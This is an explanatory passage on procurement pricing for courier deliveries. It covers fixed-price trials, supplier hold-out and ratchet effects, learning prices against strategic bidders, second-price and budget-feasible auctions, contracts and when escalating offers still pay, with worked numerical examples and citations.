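For a random share of jobs, the firm announces that $20 is the only price it will offer, and keeps to it. The other jobs also start at $20, but the program raises the offer after a refusal as usual. Couriers who need more than $20 should refuse in both groups, while those who would accept $20 but are waiting for a raise have no reason to refuse a final offer. The difference between the groups in how often couriers accept the first offer therefore measures how often they hold out for a higher one.

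Suppose couriers accept 60% of 400 fixed offers and 45% of 400 first offers that may rise. The gap is 15 percentage points, and its standard error, the typical size of a gap caused by chance, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 400 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 400) = 0.035, or 3.5 points.

The true gap is probably between 8 and 22 points. Under the usual rule, couriers turned down 55 of every 100 first offers, and they would have accepted about 15 of those 55 jobs at $20 if the price had been final. To detect a gap of only 5 points, the firm would need about 1,600 jobs in each group.

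Couriers also have to believe the announcement. *Possibly Final Offers* describes a takeover bidder that firmly announced a final offer and then raised its payment in shares by a further 10%. Couriers who have watched the firm's offers rise for a year will probably keep waiting at first, so early results would understate the gap. The firm should run the trial for several weeks, give the later results more weight, and never repost a failed job at a higher price.

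Keeping the price fixed costs money when no courier accepts it. Suppose a taxi takes the refused parcels for $70 each, and the program's later offers average $40 when couriers accept them. Keeping the price fixed then costs an average of $30 more for each parcel that a courier would have taken at a later offer.

| Method | Couriers accept the first offer | Remaining parcels | Average cost per parcel |
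|---|---|---|---|
| $20, then rising | 45% | Couriers at $40 on average | $31 |
| $20 fixed | 60% | Taxi at $70 | $40 |
| $25 fixed | 90% | Taxi at $70 | $29.50 |

The 400 fixed offers cost the firm $3,600 more than its usual rule would have. Couriers do hold out in this example, but a fixed $20 is still the most expensive method. It would cost less than the other $20 method only if the later offers averaged more than $56. A fixed $25 would cost less than both if 90% of couriers would accept it. The firm should therefore try more than one fixed price before giving up its escalation rule. It can reduce the cost of the trial by using parcels with a cheap alternative.

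### Suppliers who see both groups

The same couriers may see fixed and rising offers side by side, which can distort the gap. Some will take the fixed jobs first because the rising offers will still be there in ten minutes, so the gap overstates how much couriers hold out for higher pay. Others will pass up a fixed $20 to stay free for a job that may reach $40, so the gap understates it.

*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel et al., 2025) measured a similar distortion on Airbnb. The site charged some hosts higher fees, and a comparison of individual listings suggested that this reduced bookings by 0.345 per listing. When the researchers instead gave whole groups of similar listings the same fee, the estimated effect was about 20% smaller. In the first comparison, guests had probably moved from listings with higher fees to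 their competitors, which exaggerated the effect.

The firm can likewise assign each neighborhood to a single rule, choosing neighborhoods where different couriers work. This makes the result less precise, because parcels in the same neighborhood tend to have similar outcomes. With 20 neighborhoods of 40 parcels each and a modest within-neighborhood correlation of 0.05, the standard error rises from 3.5 to about 6 points. The firm would still notice a 15-point gap but might miss a 10-point one.

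Another option for parcels that must go the same day is to switch the whole city between rules from week to week. This works badly when suppliers can postpone a sale until the rising offers return.

A trial that varies the price itself can teach suppliers to wait. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (Wu, Johari and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a shop that randomly switches between its usual price and a small discount. Some customers who would have paid the usual price wait for the discount, so the shop overestimates how much price affects sales.

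Suppose the roles are reversed, and a firm offers couriers $20 or $21 per delivery at random, with equal probability, and buys as many deliveries as they will supply. If couriers value a gain one round later at 90% of the same gain today, Wu and colleagues' formula implies that those with a reservation price above $15.50 turn down $20 and wait for $21. When reservation prices are evenly spread, the extra dollar then appears to attract 5.5 times as many couriers as it really does. The distortion would be smaller if couriers risked losing the work to a rival by waiting.

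Wu and colleagues prove that three prices can separate patient suppliers from price-sensitive ones but two can't, so running a two-price trial for longer doesn't help. Suppose acceptance rises by 8 percentage points between $20 and $21 and by 5 between $21 and $22. Waiting lowers acceptance most at $20, because two better offers may follow, and the 3-point difference between the gaps measures this distortion. Subtracting it from the smaller gap leaves a true effect of about 2 points per dollar. This estimate is noisier than a simple comparison of two prices, so it can be less accurate in a small trial.

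### Learning from suppliers who know they are being studied

In the fixed-price trial, a courier can't raise the price by refusing. But if a program sets tomorrow's price from today's acceptances, she has a reason to refuse, and this distorts the data the program learns from.

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, studied the reverse problem, in which a seller learns what an ad space is worth to one advertiser. Suppose it is worth $1, but the advertiser refuses any price above 10 cents. An ordinary learning program earns nothing at higher prices, so it settles on 10 cents, and a program that learns faster settles there sooner. The usual measure of regret shows no problem, because 10 cents was the best price given those responses.

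Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest advertiser. The shortfall depends on the advertiser's patience. If each round is worth 99% as much to the advertiser as the one before, all its future rounds are worth about as much as 100 rounds today, a figure they call its horizon. They prove that for any learning program the seller uses, some advertiser can cause a shortfall of at least a twelfth of the horizon times the highest possible value. With a horizon of 100 and a highest value of $1, that is $8.33. If the advertiser doesn't discount the future at all, the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of sales. For an automated buyer, the equivalent of a patient advertiser is a courier company that expects to serve the firm for years and can accept losing a few jobs now.

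One of their programs resembles an escalation rule in reverse. It starts at the highest price, cuts it by a fixed percentage after each refusal and leaves it unchanged after each acceptance. It does well against an advertiser with a constant value and a short horizon, but the cuts have to be small, about 1% for a run of 10,000 sales.

For an advertiser whose value varies, Amin and colleagues divide the sales into phases. In each phase, the seller first tries every price in a fixed order, then charges the most profitable one for the rest of the phase. An advertiser that refuses good prices during the test gives up purchases it wanted, and it loses more the longer the test lasts. Its responses after the test don't affect later prices, so it has no reason to distort them.

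Slow updates also make dishonest refusals less attractive. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider a program that ignores each response for D rounds. If a supplier values each round at γ times the one before, the most it will sacrifice in any round to mislead the program is

γᴰ ÷ (1 − γ),

where 1 is the largest possible payoff from a single round. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 44 rounds limits the sacrifice to about 10% of that payoff, and a delay of 66 rounds limits it to 1%. With γ = 0.99, even the 10% limit takes nearly 700 rounds. A firm could use January's purchases to set March's prices, so that no refusal pays off for at least a month. The drawback is that it will also be slow to notice a real change in the market.

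Learning from other suppliers is better still. Amin and colleagues point out that a buyer gains nothing by misleading a seller whose prices depend only on earlier, different buyers. The firm can likewise base the rate it offers each courier company on what the other companies accept, as long as the companies don't coordinate.

Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, found this pattern in a laboratory. The ratchet effect is the tendency of workers to hold back when good results would earn them worse terms later. Participants did a simple task for a payment per unit in two periods. They held back when high individual output in the first period would reduce their own rate in the second. When the second rate depended on the whole group's output, they hardly held back unless the group could talk beforehand. Cardella and Depew also cite a field experiment by Charles Bellemare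 and Bruce Shearer at a tree-planting company, where workers held back during a trial period because low output could earn them a higher rate. Holding back work differs from refusing an offer, but in both cases workers give up some pay now to protect their future pay.

Suppliers can also distort what they report. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains, collecting more data doesn't correct the error, because the pricing rule itself causes the false reports. *SALE* (2026) proposes comparing the same people's reports when prices depend on those reports and when they don't. If a courier reports an average wait of six minutes at a restaurant when waiting is unpaid and eleven minutes when the firm pays by the minute, the extra five minutes are suspect.

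A program that learns to bid in repeated auctions can protect itself by changing what it learns. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) describes a program that adjusts the values at which it moves from one bid to the next, instead of learning a separate bid for each value. If all bidders do this, an auctioneer who keeps changing the rules earns hardly more per round than one who runs the best honest auction. The result covers most ordinary auction formats and works with any standard no-regret method, including ones that are otherwise easy to exploit.

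### Sealed bids that pay the second-lowest price

The simplest way to stop rewarding suppliers for waiting is to ask each for one sealed bid, give the job to the lowest bidder and pay that bidder the amount of the second-lowest bid. If three couriers bid their true costs of $22, $30 and $41, the first gets the job and is paid $30.

Her best bid is her true cost, $22, for the same reason that honest bids are best in a second-price ad auction. Asking for $29 would still earn her $30, and asking for $35 would lose her the job. If a rival bid $20, she could win only by bidding less, and she would then be paid $20 for work that costs her $22.

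Sealed bids don't necessarily reduce the average price. In the earlier example with two sellers and a $100 ceiling, the second-lowest bid would average $67, the same as the price under a slowly rising offer. But the auction finishes in one round, and the couriers don't have to guess when to accept.

The auction is also easy to rig. If the $30 courier agrees to bid $60, the winner receives $41 instead of $30 and can share the extra $11 with him. The $30 courier has no reason to break the agreement, because he would have to bid below $22 to win and would lose money. If all three cooperate, the price can rise to the firm's maximum. An auction that pays the winner's own bid is harder to rig, because the favored courier has to bid close to $41 and a partner with a cost of $30 could undercut her at a profit. But couriers in such an auction no longer bid their true costs.

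If the firm uses bids from one auction to set its maximum for the same couriers in the next, they will distort their bids, as advertisers do when their bids determine their own minimum prices. *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2014) shows that a constant limit is best if the auctioneer already knows how bidders' values are distributed. If not, some learning can help. The paper's method, which raises the minimum price once after a high enough bid, increased a seller's revenue by up to 23% in numerical examples. The paper also mentions two simpler precautions. Researchers at Yahoo left out the highest bid in each auction when estimating values (a buyer would leave out the lowest), and other sellers pool data from many kinds of ad so that no single bidder has much influence.

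An auction can work even with a short deadline if suppliers are already waiting. *CrowdManager* (Minder, Seuken and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that pays crowd workers a small fee to stand by, then asks for their minimum pay and how many tasks they want. It pays each chosen worker the most they could have asked for and still been chosen. In simulations, the system cost less than fixed prices in most settings and found enough workers in many cases where fixed prices didn't. The designers didn't test it with real workers.

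### Buying as much as a budget allows

*Pricing Mechanisms for Crowdsourcing Markets* (Singer and Mittal, 2013) describes a method that a firm with many similar tasks and a fixed budget can use. The program collects bids, sorts them from lowest to highest, and finds the highest bid it can afford to pay to everyone who bid that amount or less.

Suppose the budget is $100 and five couriers bid $10, $15, $20, $24 and $30 for one delivery each. Four deliveries at $24 cost $96, but five at $30 would cost $150, so the price is $24. A buyer who knew each courier's cost and paid exactly that could buy all five deliveries for $99. Singer and Mittal prove that a buyer using their price always gets at least half as many tasks as a buyer who knew everyone's costs could.

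When workers arrive one at a time, the program offers later workers a price based on earlier bids. A worker's own bid can't change what she receives, so she has no reason to exaggerate. The proof assumes each worker arrives only once, so if the same couriers bid every day, the firm should leave out a courier's own earlier bids when it sets her price.

Singer and Mittal guarantee only that this version will buy at least 1/360 of the best possible number of tasks. They also simulated this version with bids from 391 real workers on Mechanical Turk, who wanted an average of 16 cents to estimate areas in a set of pie charts. With budgets from $50 to $1,000, it bought about half of the ideal number of tasks, and the price usually settled to within a cent or two after 16 to 32 bids.

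In another test, workers could bid up to 15 times and received the amount they bid if the program accepted it. Average bids rose among workers whose bids were always accepted and fell among those whose bids were always rejected. Only two of the rejected workers remained after the eighth round, although they earned 3 cents for every bid. The groups soon became small, and the averages may have changed partly because of who left. Still, the test suggests that suppliers ask for more from a buyer that accepts every bid, and that a buyer that rejects too many will run out of suppliers.

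Both kinds of auction are expensive when only one supplier is cheap. Singer and Mittal show that if one worker can do all the work for almost nothing and the others want a high price, any method that makes honest bidding each worker's best strategy and guarantees that the work gets done has to pay the cheap worker that high price.

### Fixed prices, contracts and referral to a person

A published price is the easiest method to explain to suppliers. In *Optimal Selling Strategies*, Riley and Zeckhauser (1983) proved that a seller who meets customers one at a time does best by naming a single price to each and moving on if the customer refuses. Haggling lets the seller charge eager customers more, but it also encourages them to refuse, which loses the seller more than the higher prices gain. The proof requires that the seller can commit to a strategy and that customers care only about their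 average gain, not about risk.

The equivalent for a buyer is to make each courier only one offer per job and offer any raise to someone else, as DoorDash does. A courier who refuses $23 then won't get a higher offer for the same job.

If suppliers dislike risk, an occasional second offer can be worthwhile. Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser (2001), in *When to Haggle*, show that a seller facing a cautious buyer can gain by making a second offer only some of the time. Similarly, a courier who would be content with $20 may not turn it down for a one-in-three chance of $30. The program must make the second offer at random with that probability and otherwise drop the job, even on a busy afternoon.

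A longer contract suits a firm with steady demand. If the firm agrees on a rate for three months of deliveries, couriers can't hold out for a higher offer on a single job, and 200 parcels a day should attract more bidders than one parcel would. The two sides then bargain when the contract is renewed, and a courier that expects a rate cut if it seems too efficient has a reason to hide how low its costs are. Tying the renewal rate to published courier prices can reduce this incentive.

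A person should handle purchases that involve only one supplier, an unusual specification or a large sum. If an employee costs $40 an hour, a 15-minute negotiation costs $10, which is reasonable for a $5,000 machine part but not for most $20 deliveries. The employee can look for another supplier, change the specification or cancel the purchase. If she approves a higher offer every time, suppliers will learn to hold out with her too.

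### When raising the offer is still the better choice

Raising offers works well when there are many independent suppliers, because a supplier who waits for a higher offer will probably lose the job. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial holding back in an experiment without competition, but it nearly disappeared when they introduced competition, whether market conditions favored the workers or the firms. If ten couriers are free and don't coordinate, a firm has little to gain from organizing an auction for a single parcel.

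One-off purchases are also suitable, since suppliers haven't seen the buyer's earlier raises and the price won't affect a later sale. The exception is a platform where most buyers use the same default program, because suppliers there may know the rule before the firm's first purchase.

When a deadline is urgent, a failed purchase can cost more than an overpayment. If a late parcel would cost the firm $100 and no taxi is available, paying $40 to a courier who would have accepted $20 is much cheaper than refusing and missing the deadline. The firm should keep this exception for jobs that really are urgent, because if it marks half its parcels that way, couriers have a reason to wait for those and ignore the rest.
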